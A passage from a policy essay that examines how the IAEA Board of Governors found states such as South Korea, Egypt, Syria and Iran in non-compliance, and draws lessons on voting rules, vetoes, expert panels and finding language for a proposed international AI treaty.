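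| Romania, 1992 | Non-compliance (oral report) | Chair's statement, using the same word | For information only |
| North Korea, 1993 | Non-compliance | Finding, by resolution | Yes |
| Libya, 2004 | Breach | Finding, by resolution | For information only |
| South Korea, 2004 | Failures to report; serious concern | Chair's statement, no finding | No |
| Egypt, 2005 | Repeated failures; matter of concern | Chair's statement, no finding | No |
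| Iran, 2005 | Breach | Finding, by resolution | Yes, the following year |
| Syria, 2011 | None of these terms | Finding, by resolution | Yes |

The Board was fairly consistent in the most serious cases but less so with states that had cooperated. Romania had already resolved its problem when the Director General described it to the Board, yet the Board still called it "non-compliance" and informed the Security Council. Libya had worked secretly on uranium enrichment for more than a decade and had obtained designs for a nuclear weapon. After it gave up the programme and opened its sites, the Board found it in non-compliance but praised its cooperation and asked for no action. South Korea and Egypt also cooperated, and the Board could have treated them the same way.

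The Board made findings after ElBaradei wrote "breach" and none after he wrote "concern". His wording may have influenced the governors, or he and they may both have been responding to how serious the facts were. The Board also made a finding on Syria after a report that used neither term, so a finding didn't depend on the wording.

### South Korea and Egypt

In August 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that scientists at a state research institute had used lasers to enrich uranium in 2000 without declaring it. They had produced only about 200 milligrams. The government said it had discovered the experiments in June, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol. Inspectors then learned of other undeclared work. In the early 1980s scientists had irradiated 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium and studied how to separate the plutonium. They had also converted uranium in the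 1980s and tried a chemical method of enrichment between 1979 and 1981. The agency had noticed the chemical experiment in open sources, and South Korea described it only after the agency asked.

South Korea said its scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. According to ElBaradei's memoirs, the government dismissed staff and set up a new oversight body. In November the Board's chair, Ingrid Hall of Canada, said members shared ElBaradei's serious concern. She added that the quantities were not significant and that nothing suggested the experiments had continued. The Board adopted no resolution.

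This outcome was politically convenient. South Korea was an American ally and took part in the talks about North Korea's nuclear weapons, and it reportedly lobbied hard in Washington to avoid comparison with North Korea and Iran. John Bolton, a senior State Department official, suggested reporting South Korea to the Security Council, which some observers saw as a way to make it easier to refer Iran as well. The American ambassador eventually told the Board that South Korea's violation wasn't worth reporting.

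Egypt's case began when IAEA staff noticed scientific publications that described undeclared nuclear work. Egypt had failed to declare 67 kilograms of uranium tetrafluoride (a compound used in processing uranium), 3 kilograms of uranium metal and some fuel rods enriched to 10 percent. Its researchers had also irradiated small amounts of uranium and thorium and dissolved them in undeclared laboratories. Egypt said it had misunderstood the rules for small quantities used in research. ElBaradei blamed poor oversight and neglect and saw no evidence of a weapons programme, and the Board again made no finding.

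Because ElBaradei is Egyptian, critics suspected that he would be lenient towards Egypt. But Heinonen told Findlay that ElBaradei was keen to pursue the case, partly because he was standing for re-election. Either national loyalty or the wish to be re-elected would be a reason for a director to hand such a case to a deputy.

Pierre Goldschmidt, who headed the safeguards department at the time, criticises both outcomes in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*. South Korea had denied its plutonium experiments in 1999 and had refused to let inspectors visit its laser centre in 2002 and 2003. Some of Egypt's violations were decades old, but its irradiation experiments had taken place between 1990 and 2003. Goldschmidt also rejects the defence that Egyptian scientists had published some of their work, because any state could then excuse a secret experiment by publishing something about it. He argues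 that a small quantity of material does not by itself make a violation trivial, since the Board had not considered Iran's centrifuge tests trivial even though they used only 1.6 kilograms of uranium gas. He accepts that neither South Korea nor Egypt showed signs of military involvement or a systematic policy of concealment.

His remedy is to treat any special report on a state as a report of non-compliance unless the Director General explicitly says otherwise. The Board would also make belated findings against South Korea and Egypt and send them to the Security Council for information only.

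Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, defends the Board in the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*. In his account, governors asked mainly whether a violation had implications for international peace and security, and in South Korea's case they saw no evidence that the government wanted the means to make nuclear weapons. He thinks a fixed definition of non-compliance would be risky, because a majority could refuse to act on a dangerous violation that fell outside it. Discretion also lets governments give a state the benefit of the doubt or leave time for diplomacy. Jenkins would use earlier cases as guidance, somewhat like case law. But he admits that the Board doesn't spell out its reasons, so later governors have to guess why it didn't find South Korea non-compliant.

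Goldschmidt has the better argument about the finding, and Jenkins about the response. South Korea broke its agreement, but it probably did not threaten international peace, which is a separate question. Eight months earlier, the Board had found that Libya was in breach but not a threat to peace. Jenkins concedes that a formal finding against South Korea would have been useful, though he thinks its absence did no lasting damage. Goldschmidt is more worried, because Iran has tried to use the inconsistency in its own defence.

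The default rule is harder to support, because the Secretariat might well write fewer special reports if each one counted as an accusation. It had already changed its vocabulary after the old word began to have consequences. The rule would also let the Director General prevent a finding by adding one sentence to a report. Goldschmidt thinks officials would still report serious violations, since a cover-up could ruin the agency's credibility. Findlay objects to the loss of flexibility and thinks reopening the two old cases would be like trying someone twice, but he too wants the Board to report every violation to the Security Council, at least for information.

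An AI council could keep its discretion over penalties but be required to rule on the charge itself. It would state in writing, with reasons, whether Norland had broken a specific obligation, even if it then decided that a minor breach deserved no penalty. Norland could compare those reasons with the ones given in an ally's case.

### When the staff disagree

The Director General reports on behalf of the whole Secretariat, so the Board may not learn that the Secretariat's experts disagree. Yousry Abushady, an Egyptian who headed a section in the safeguards department, rejected the conclusion that the bombed building in Syria had been a reactor. His section did not handle Syria, but he had experience designing reactors and considered the alleged one impossible. Agency sources told Findlay that the department gave Abushady a full hearing and then overruled him. Abushady says he resigned in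 protest.

Findlay thinks Abushady damaged his credibility by complaining in a television interview that the agency had treated Egypt badly. The complaint may be a reason to check his technical argument carefully, but it doesn't refute that argument. Later evidence favoured the department, but governments voting on Syria in 2011 still needed to know his objections and how his colleagues had answered them.

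Another disagreement may have reached only part of the Board. At a briefing in February 2010, governments asked whether Syria had violated its agreement by refusing an inspection at a small research reactor. The IAEA's legal adviser said that a flat refusal would be inconsistent with Syria's obligations, but quickly added that the two sides were discussing a new date. Heinonen, who by then headed the safeguards department, later said privately that he would have called it non-compliance. His remark appears in a leaked American diplomatic cable, so the United States knew of his view, but other governments on the Board may not have.

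A written dissent, attached to the report together with the majority's reply, would give every government the same information. The dissents over Iraq's aluminium tubes showed readers that the experts disagreed, though they didn't prevent a mistake. The IAEA has also occasionally had a separate "red team" recheck a conclusion. Both practices would suit an AI treaty, where inspectors may come from the accusing or the accused country. If a Chinese inspector dissents from a finding against China, written reasons would let other governments test the argument instead of judging it mainly by the inspector's nationality.

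### Other ways to decide

When states vote on a finding, the result can depend on the voting rule as much as on the evidence. The finding against Syria, which 17 of the IAEA Board's 35 members supported, would still have passed if it had needed two-thirds of the votes cast. It would have failed by one vote if it had needed a majority of all members, and it would also have failed under a consensus rule.

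A voting rule that makes it easy to find a breach lets an accuser with enough allies condemn an innocent state, especially if governments that doubt the evidence abstain. Findlay suggests in his Arms Control Association article that governors on the IAEA Board may abstain partly because the issues are technically complex. A stricter rule lets a guilty state's allies block the finding, and the accused state may have a vote too. Iraq was a member of the Board in 1991, and the United States feared that Iraq and its supporters would obstruct decisions. The Security Council therefore gave the task of inspecting Iraq to the Director General rather than to the agency as a whole.

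If the director made the finding alone, governments could not trade votes over it, but one person's bias could decide the case. Jenkins recalls that in 2005 ElBaradei openly tried to keep governments from finding Iran in non-compliance. Jenkins thinks Iran would most likely have avoided the finding if ElBaradei had made the decision. A director with the opposite bias could find a state in breach on weak evidence.

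Independent specialists could also make the finding. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, list two agreements that provide for expert fact-finding, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a 1977 treaty against hostile modification of the environment. Suppose a panel has five specialists, each of whom independently reaches the right answer in 80 percent of cases. If they decided by majority, they would condemn about 6 percent of innocent states and catch 94 percent of violators. If they had to be unanimous, they would condemn 0.03 percent of innocent states but catch only 33 percent of violators.

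Specialists who all rely on the same faulty meter will make the same mistake, so these figures are a best case. Many AI specialists also have ties to companies that would gain or lose from a finding. And some of the questions are partly political. A panel can establish that a university failed to report 20 chips, but deciding whether that deserves a public finding also takes political judgement. Findlay thinks the IAEA's Board is the right place for such judgement, because its members know more about safeguards than their colleagues at the Security Council do. He disagrees with an international commission that in 2009 wanted the IAEA to confine itself to technical criteria.

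A court would give reasons and hear both sides, but an accused state can often keep a case out of court. Under the Antarctic Treaty and the nuclear test ban treaty, for example, a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if both sides agree. Judges also have no inspectors, so a good forgery or selectively chosen secret documents could lead them to rule against an innocent state. The chemical weapons treaty lets its organisation ask the court for an advisory opinion. A similar power in an AI treaty would help more with legal questions, such as whether discarded updates count as training, than with a dispute about what Norland's chips did in March.

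Finally, each state could judge for itself. During the negotiations on the chemical weapons treaty, the United States insisted that the treaty's governing body should not vote on whether a member was complying. The final text nevertheless allows the conference of member states to review compliance. According to Dorn and Scott, the United States still maintained that the final decision belonged to each state. Dorn and Scott expected the organisation's decisions to carry more weight than national accusations, which usually come from unfriendly countries.

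A government that judges for itself can act on a real violation that an international body has missed, and no ally of the accused can veto its judgement. Israel bombed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1981 because it didn't trust IAEA inspections. Dorn and Scott consider its doubts well founded, although they question whether the attack was legal. But a government acting on its own judgement doesn't have to convince anyone else first, and in 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. A government's accusation can also fail even when it is true, because other governments may dismiss it as hostile propaganda and refuse to join sanctions.

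Private groups can sometimes name violators when governments won't. The 1997 treaty against landmines has no governing body, but in 1999 Landmine Monitor, a group of campaigning organisations, named three countries as violators. A similar group could publish satellite images of a suspected data centre, but it would have no right to go inside.

### Vetoes in the MIRI draft

The draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues combines a vote of states with the judgement of individual governments. Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the Executive Council. Article XI lets the Council determine that a violation has occurred, but has no voting rule of its own. The draft doesn't define "proactive", so someone could argue that a ruling on a state's complaint is reactive, which would leave no rule for the vote. A finding probably does need consensus, and these articles don't exclude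 an accused member from the decision. The United States or China could therefore veto a finding against itself, just as it could veto an inspection of its own sites.

Norland would have no veto. It would have some protection from a false accusation, because both powers would have to support the finding and they are usually rivals. But if Norland were guilty and allied to one of them, that ally could block the finding. The two powers might also agree too readily if Norland's data centre competed with companies in both countries. The Council may invite other members to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but those members can't vote.

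Scher and colleagues expect that the Council may admit more members. Under a consensus rule, each new member would add another veto. Suppose each member would independently block 10 percent of justified findings, out of loyalty or self-interest. A council of two would then approve 81 percent of justified findings, a council of five 59 percent, and a council of ten 35 percent.

To get around the veto, the draft lets both powers reach their own conclusions from the technical body's data and their own intelligence. If China vetoed a finding against itself, the United States would still have the data. Scher and colleagues believe both powers will require this independence, and point to nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow that left verification to the two parties. They are probably right about what the powers would accept. Sharing the data would also limit many disputes to how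 to interpret it.

However, a government's own conclusion could have severe consequences. The draft's rule on force requires credible evidence that a state is working towards superintelligence, but under Article II, AI development that breaks the training limits without authorisation "shall be assumed" to have that aim. If Norland used its two undocumented days to retrain an old model beyond the limit, an accuser would need credible evidence only of that run, not of an intent to build superintelligence. The Council reviews each use of force afterwards, but if that review also requires consensus, a Council member that attacked Norland by mistake could veto a ruling against itself. A member could also veto a formal finding that it had breached the treaty, but that would not stop the other power from attacking it.

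An independent panel could reduce this danger without removing anyone's veto. The draft already lets the Council ask the technical body to compile documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution. But the Council can recall that body's director, either power can veto the body's decisions, and Article XI gives no role to a court or outside experts. The treaty could establish a pool of specialists, appointed for fixed terms before any case arises. Five would be drawn for each case, none of them from the accusing or the accused state. They would read the technical file and publish their view of the facts, any dissents, and the obligation those facts would violate. The Council would still decide on the finding and the response. But a power could no longer veto a well-supported finding out of public view, and if it wanted to attack Norland against the panel's view, it would have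 to explain why the panel was wrong.

The United States and China might refuse to show outsiders their secrets. An opinion that one of them had probably broken the treaty could also encourage the other to strike. They might accept a panel sooner for accusations against other countries, which need it more because they have no veto.

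## How the IAEA found Iran in non-compliance, 2003–2026

The IAEA's Board of Governors has found Iran in non-compliance twice, in September 2005 and in June 2025. Each time, inspectors had spent years asking about nuclear work that Iran had not declared. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the second finding, and Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites.

### The first finding and the 2015 deal

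In August 2002 an Iranian exile group announced that Iran had built nuclear facilities without telling the IAEA. Some of the group's information proved accurate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026), a chronology for American lawmakers. In 2003 ElBaradei told the Board that Iran had done undeclared nuclear work for years, and he described this as "breaches".

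The Board could have made a finding on those facts in November 2003. It waited almost two years because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which suspended its enrichment work during the talks. Iran restarted some of the suspended work in August 2005, and on 24 September the Board found it in non-compliance over the failures that ElBaradei had reported in 2003. In February 2006 the Board reported Iran to the Security Council. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council adopted six resolutions requiring Iran to suspend enrichment and cooperate with inspectors, and several imposed sanctions. Iran did not meet most of these requirements.

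The 2005 finding concerned undeclared material and facilities. The agency took another ten years to reach a conclusion about weapons work, the subject of the "alleged studies" documents. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany to limit its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief. It also agreed a timetable with the IAEA for answering the remaining questions. In December the agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear weapon before the end of 2003. The Board noted Iran's cooperation and closed its consideration of the matter, without ruling on whether the weapons work had broken the safeguards agreement or stating what would happen if new evidence about the same years turned up.

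No international body had the power to decide whether Iran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal. A joint commission monitored the deal, but each government judged compliance for itself, as the Congressional Research Service explains. Iran stayed within the deal's limits until after the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions. It began exceeding them in July 2019, and in February 2021 it stopped allowing the extra inspections the deal had introduced, including those under the Additional Protocol.

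Iran went far beyond the deal's limits when it enriched uranium to 60 percent, close to the 90 percent used in weapons. The safeguards agreement sets no limit on enrichment, so this did not breach it as long as Iran declared the material and let inspectors check it.

### Uranium at undeclared sites

In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from a warehouse in Tehran, and the IAEA later obtained it. In 2019 the agency asked Iran about possible undeclared material at four places. Rafael Grossi, Director General since December 2019, reported the results in the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), dated 26 February. The table also includes the explanations Iran gave in a note to the agency in June 2025.

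| Site | What the IAEA thinks happened there | What inspectors found | Iran's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Storage of nuclear material or badly contaminated equipment until 2018 | Particles of natural, low-enriched and slightly depleted uranium | Ordinary warehouses; sabotage |
| Varamin | Small-scale processing of uranium ore, 1999–2003 | Particles consistent with uranium conversion | A plant for extracting sodium sulphate; sabotage |
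| Marivan | Explosive tests in preparation for using neutron detectors | Particles of depleted uranium | A former mine, later used to dispose of old munitions |
| Lavisan-Shian | Drilling and chemical processing of uranium metal | Nothing, because Iran had levelled the site in 2003 and 2004 | The city needed the land for a road |

The particles were strong evidence that uranium had been at the first three sites. They were "anthropogenic", meaning that people had processed the uranium. Some of the particles at Turquzabad contained uranium-236, an isotope that forms inside nuclear reactors. Several kinds of uranium had therefore reached a place that Iran described as a warehouse district for detergents, food and tyres. The work that the agency suspected at Varamin could not explain this variety either, so some of the uranium must have come from somewhere else.

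Inspectors took these samples up to 17 years after the suspected work had ended and, at Varamin, after Iran had demolished most of the buildings, but computation leaves no comparable residue for inspectors to sample.

The agency stopped pursuing two of the four cases. In January 2022 it told Iran that Lavisan-Shian was "no longer outstanding", because Iran was providing too little information and the site was gone. It used the same phrase for Marivan in 2023, after Iran had offered a possible explanation for the particles there. The agency did not change its view of what Iran had done in either case. Iran nevertheless told other members that its cooperation had led to the conclusion of two cases. The agency invited this claim by using the same label for a case Iran had partly explained and a case inspectors had given up on.

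Inspectors found a separate discrepancy in March 2022, when they checked 302.7 kilograms of natural uranium that a laboratory had sent to Iran's conversion plant and the amount did not match Iran's declaration. Iran corrected the plant's accounts in 2024, but the correction implied that the laboratory had sent less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004. This moved the discrepancy to the laboratory's experiments from 1995 to 2000. The IAEA said measurement error could not explain it. Iran called the calculation incorrect and wanted to reopen the plant's accounts.

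The missing amount was too small to be of much use as bomb material. The undeclared experiments had produced about 10 kilograms of uranium metal, according to *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025). The IAEA's safeguards glossary sets a significant quantity of natural uranium at 10 tonnes, a thousand times as much. The missing uranium still mattered because the agency thought Iran had used some of the metal to make neutron sources, which start the chain reaction in a bomb.

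### Explanations that the agency rejected

Grossi told the Board that Iran had repeatedly either not answered the agency's questions or given answers that were not "technically credible". For example, Iran said that a plant at Varamin had extracted sodium sulphate. Inspectors might expect such a plant to leave traces of the chemical, but they found none. Iran replied, correctly, that the lack of traces did not prove that the work had never happened, but a sodium sulphate plant also wouldn't explain the uranium found there.

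Satellite images showed people scraping and landscaping the ground at Turquzabad from early November 2018, about six weeks after Israel's prime minister had named the site in a speech. Iran said a tenant was restoring the land before returning it to the landlord. The agency believed some shipping containers had left the site intact that year. In August 2023 Iran replied that workers had dismantled all the containers there, and promised to prove it. The agency was still waiting for that proof in February 2025. Iran later pointed to a video of how quickly workers could take a container apart, but the video could show only that Iran's account was possible.

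In June 2023 Iran said it had exhausted its efforts to find out where the particles came from. By May 2025 it was blaming sabotage. This was conceivable, because Israeli agents had operated in Iran for years and Israel wanted the agency to suspect Iran. But saboteurs would have had to plant particles typical of uranium conversion at Varamin and several kinds of uranium at Turquzabad before the inspectors came. Iran mentioned clues found by its security services and said that supporting documents might follow, but inspectors could not test the claim without them.

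When a state's explanation fails in this way, the accusation becomes the best available account of the evidence, but it isn't proven. How strong that account is depends on the charge. The particles made it very likely that Iran had kept undeclared uranium at these places, but they could not show what Iran meant to do with it.

### The report of May 2025 and Iran's reply

In November 2024 the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment by the spring. He delivered a 22-page report on 31 May 2025, in which the agency linked the four sites and the missing uranium for the first time. It concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Marivan and Varamin had belonged to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that lasted until the early 2000s, and that Iran had stored material or equipment from it at Turquzabad from 2009 to 2018.

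Some of the details pointed clearly towards weapons. According to Albright and colleagues, the agency assessed that Iran had carried out explosive tests at Marivan in 2003, four of them with full-scale hemispherical implosion systems, which use explosives to squeeze the core of a bomb. The agency also thought Iran had planned a test with natural or depleted uranium in the core, but it had no information on whether that test took place. More recently, Iran had obtained confidential agency documents, including questions inspectors planned to ask.

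The agency also reported that it had no credible indications of an undeclared structured programme still under way. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* called this conclusion critical and used the report to argue for a new nuclear deal. Albright and colleagues thought the agency had understated the problem by not naming the weapons programme, and they wanted the Board to send the case to the Security Council. Neither side disputed that Iran had broken its duty to declare nuclear material.

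Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna answered within three days, in *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). The agency circulated the full text to all members on 3 June, nine days before the vote, so governments could compare the charge with the defence. They had not been able to do this with the September 2008 report.

Iran's main objection was that the Board had closed the file in 2015. But inspectors took the samples in 2019 and 2020, and closing a case doesn't normally protect a state from new evidence. The objection is stronger for Lavisan-Shian, which inspectors had first visited in 2004.

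Iran also argued that the agency had relied entirely on documents from Israel, an enemy that had assassinated Iranian scientists. But the agency's own inspectors had collected the particles, so it had independent physical evidence for the charge of undeclared material. It had much less for the charge of weapons work, such as the implosion tests. Iran said that the photographs of neutron detectors at Marivan came from Israel and might be fakes, and traces of depleted uranium can't show that someone detonated a test device.

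Iran's most relevant complaint about due process was that the agency had published allegations without first putting them to Iran. Its Permanent Mission in Vienna listed the drilling of a uranium metal disc, the neutron sources, certain gas cylinders at Varamin and the conclusion about a structured programme. Iran was wrong about the disc, which was already in the February report. Some of its other complaints look justified, since Albright and colleagues also described the cylinder details and the link between the four sites as new. If Iran first read these claims on 31 May, it had 12 days to answer them, though they concerned events more than 20 years old.

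Iran cited 493 inspections in 2024 as evidence of its cooperation, 72 percent of all inspections in the 32 states that had safeguards agreements but no Additional Protocol in force. The inspections are evidence that Iran let inspectors into its declared plants, but not that it cooperated over Varamin and Turquzabad, which it had never declared.

### What the Board found on 12 June 2025

The Board adopted its resolution by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. The resolution, which has the same title as the February report (IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025)), contains three separate findings.

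In paragraph 3 the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly over undeclared material and activities constituted non-compliance. In paragraph 4 it found, under Article 19 of the safeguards agreement, that the agency was "not able to verify" that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. In paragraph 5 it found that Grossi could not give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful, and that this raised questions for the Security Council.

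The Board based its finding of non-compliance on how Iran had responded since 2019 to questions about its undeclared work in the early 2000s, not on the work itself, which the preamble only mentions. The Board did not find that Iran was building a nuclear weapon or had diverted material to one. It expressed concern about Iran's highly enriched uranium but did not call it a violation.

Iran and the agency also disagreed about early notice of new plants. In 2003 Iran accepted a rule, called modified Code 3.1, that requires a state to send the agency design information as soon as it decides to build a nuclear facility. Under the older rule, a state could wait until about 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran stopped applying the new rule in 2021 and called it a voluntary part of the 2015 deal. The agency replied that under the safeguards agreement, neither side can change such arrangements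 alone. The Board restated Iran's duty but left the dispute out of its finding of non-compliance.

The Board's narrow finding that Iran had not cooperated suited the evidence, because the Board needed only the agency's questions, their dates and Iran's answers to support it. The Board would have had to rely much more on the Israeli archive to show that Iran had once worked on a bomb.

The Board also told Iran to remedy the non-compliance by explaining the particles, saying where the material or contaminated equipment was now, handing over documents and giving access. The Board delayed its report to the Security Council, and the UK government (2025) described the delay as a "final opportunity" for Iran to cooperate.

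If Iran was telling the truth, it could not meet one of these demands, because a state can't say where to find material it never had. Iraq was in that position in 2002. But inspectors had found no traces of the weapons Iraq supposedly still had, whereas the particles showed that some uranium had been at Turquzabad, and Iran had to explain at least that.

### The strikes and the loss of access

On the day of the vote, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, 13 June, but Israel began its attack that morning. The United States joined later, and the bombing lasted until 24 June. It hit a reactor under construction and seven facilities known to have contained nuclear material.

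The agency stopped inspections for safety reasons, with Iran's agreement, and withdrew all its inspectors by the end of June. On 2 July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation. That September, the IAEA reported that since 13 June it had received no accounts of nuclear material and had entered no safeguarded facility except the Bushehr power plant.

The most urgent problem was Iran's highly enriched uranium. Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). At 60 percent, that contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kilograms that the IAEA calls a significant quantity. The agency aims to detect the diversion of one significant quantity within a month. On 13 June Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that Iran would take "special measures" to protect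 its nuclear material. Grossi replied the same day that Iran must declare any transfer. Nobody outside Iran has been able to check the material since.

In August 2025 Iran proposed to consider inspections of undamaged facilities case by case. For the bombed ones, it would send a report within a month of an agreement and then negotiate access. Grossi answered that Iran could not suspend the safeguards agreement, but he offered to adapt inspection methods to Iran's security concerns. He and Araghchi signed an agreement on resuming cooperation in Cairo on 9 September. By November, inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged facilities but not to the bombed ones.

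Meanwhile, Britain, France and Germany had used the "snapback" clause of the 2015 deal to restore the old Security Council resolutions, which applied again from 28 September 2025. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and the agency had to stop almost all the safeguards work it had resumed.

### The report to the Security Council

The table lists the Board's main decisions on Iran's compliance.

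| Date | Decision | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | Found non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| 12 June 2025 | Found non-compliance and inability to verify | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| 10 June 2026 | Recalled both findings and demanded access | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

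The Board made its second finding of non-compliance on 12 June 2025, before the bombing of Iranian sites. In its resolution of 10 June 2026, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board recalled that finding and regretted that Iran had failed to remedy its non-compliance for 12 months. Some accounts misdate the finding to 2026. Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) reported that the Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2026 for keeping inspectors out of the bombed sites. This error makes the finding look like a response to what Iran did after the bombing.

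China, Russia and Niger opposed the resolution of 9 September 2026. In a joint statement with Iran, Russia and China said reporting the case to the Security Council lacked a legal basis and risked politicising a technical matter. Russia's ambassador to the agency called the resolution "disgraceful", according to *Russia slams IAEA board's 'disgraceful' resolution against Iran* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV.

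The legal objection is weak. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the Board "shall" report non-compliance it has found, and if anything it had waited too long. The complaint about politics is harder to dismiss, since the United States was at war with Iran when it sponsored the resolution and voted for it. But the resolution would still have passed, by 19 votes to 3, without its four sponsors (the United States, Britain, France and Germany). The finding of June 2025, which the same four proposed, would have passed without them by 15 to 3.

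Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, said the strikes had made safe access to the bombed facilities "materially impossible". President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. At the Board's meeting on 19 November, the four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" and replied that Grossi had repeatedly said there was no current technical reason to keep inspectors away (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*).

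An outsider can't judge whether a damaged tunnel is safe to enter. But Iran could tell the agency in writing, without a visit, how much uranium it has and where it last saw it, so the physical danger doesn't explain why it hasn't. Fear of another attack might explain it, since an attacker could also use a precise location.

The IAEA inspected only Bushehr in the three months before the November meeting. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), which describes a confidential agency report of 13 November, says the agency still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Iran might have had to describe the plant much earlier if it had followed modified Code 3.1. The Security Council is unlikely to act, because Russia and China can veto any new measure.

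### Did politics decide the timing?

Iran maintained that the agency had acted under political pressure from the United States and the three European governments. Those governments did influence the schedule. In November 2024 they sponsored the request for a comprehensive report by spring 2025. The Europeans' power to restore UN sanctions was due to expire that October, and the governments probably wanted a finding before then. The Board voted during talks between the United States and Iran, which it endorsed in the same resolution.

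However, politics had delayed a finding for much longer than it hastened one. The agency took samples at Turquzabad in February 2019, and between 2020 and 2024 the Board adopted five resolutions that urged Iran to cooperate but did not find it in non-compliance. A Board that followed only the evidence could probably have made the same finding in 2022. Politics also delayed the finding in the first case, which governments held back in 2003 and made in 2005 after diplomacy had faltered.

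The claim is therefore right about the date, but this doesn't make the finding false. Iran had failed to answer the agency's questions regardless of when the Board voted. Political timing is harmful because a state can't predict when its conduct will lead to a finding. Iran had ignored five resolutions without being found in non-compliance, and may reasonably have expected a sixth of the same kind.

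### Was the finding proof of a bomb?

According to paragraph 4 of the resolution, the agency was *not able* to verify that there had been *no* diversion to nuclear weapons. A hurried reader can easily take this double negative to mean that the agency had found a diversion, but the resolution is not proof that Iran was building a bomb in 2025.

The Board also drew selectively on Grossi's report. It repeated his conclusions about undeclared material, the past programme and the stock of enriched uranium, but left out his statement that he had no credible indications of a current, undeclared structured programme. The omission was misleading and one more sentence would have fixed it, but governments that wanted to pressure Iran had little reason to add one.

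It is unclear how much the finding influenced the decision to attack. An air campaign against several protected sites takes much longer than a day to prepare, so Israel must have planned it before the vote. The finding may still have affected the date or made the attack easier to defend abroad. But the sequence alone doesn't show that the Board caused the war or that Israel would have held back if the vote had failed.

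Israel could also argue for attacking without relying on the finding. The agency had itself measured a stock of highly enriched uranium large enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further, though Grossi stressed that this did not mean Iran had a weapon. A government worried about what Iran could do soon might have seen the same danger even if Iran had had no undeclared sites. The Board's finding concerned Iran's failure to answer questions and could not establish that an attack was necessary.

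### Did the strikes destroy the evidence?

The strikes did little damage to the evidence that the Board had considered. None of the four undeclared sites is on the agency's list of bombed facilities. Iran had levelled Lavisan-Shian by 2004, demolished most of Varamin in the same year and cleared Turquzabad by 2019. The control bunker at Marivan was already gone too. The samples were safe with the agency. The only evidence that might have been lost is the equipment that left Turquzabad in 2018, since nobody outside Iran knows where it went.

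The strikes did much more damage to the agency's knowledge of Iran's current programme. Before 13 June 2025, inspectors regularly measured the highly enriched uranium. Afterwards, Araghchi said it lay under the rubble, while Grossi said in March 2026 that his agency believed a significant amount was in the tunnels at Isfahan. Both statements may be true, but inspectors can't confirm either. If Iran presents less than 440.9 kilograms, the agency will have to decide whether the bombing scattered the rest or Iran hid it, and its usual estimates of measurement error won't help much.

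The attack also gave Iran a reason to refuse to cooperate. It could argue that inspections had not protected its plants and that information given to the agency might guide the next strike. Iran remains responsible for the law suspending cooperation and for withholding its accounts, but its refusal was a foreseeable result of the bombing. The renewed war in February 2026 ended most of the access that Grossi had regained through negotiation.

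So the claim is true of the most important question in June 2025, which was whether Iran was then moving towards a weapon. Inspectors were in the country and due to see the new enrichment plant within a day. A visit might have settled very little, because Iran could have shown them an empty hall, but they would still have learned where the plant was and whether it was running.

### What an AI treaty could copy and avoid

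The IAEA's narrow charge against Iran is the most useful part of the case to copy. If inspectors asked Norland five times for the missing job logs and got no proper answer, the Council could find that Norland had failed to cooperate. It would need only the letters and their dates, and could leave open whether the chips trained a forbidden model. Norland would also get a list of what to hand over, as Iran did. The list should include an alternative to each demand for a state that can't meet it. For example, a customer's records or a rerun of the job could replace a log that no longer exists.

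The finding should then include what the inspectors concluded in Norland's favour. If they saw no sign that training was continuing, the Council should have to say so in the same document, with the same prominence. The finding should also avoid double negatives. "Inspectors do not know what 4,000 chips did for two days in March" is harder to misread than a finding that they can't verify the absence of prohibited training.

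The IAEA's ambiguous way of closing cases made the argument over Iran's 2015 file much longer than it needed to be. An AI treaty should require the record of a closed case to show whether the state explained the matter, inspectors ran out of evidence, or governments dropped the question as part of a deal. The Council should be able to reopen a case if inspectors find new evidence, but not merely because a new government dislikes the old settlement.

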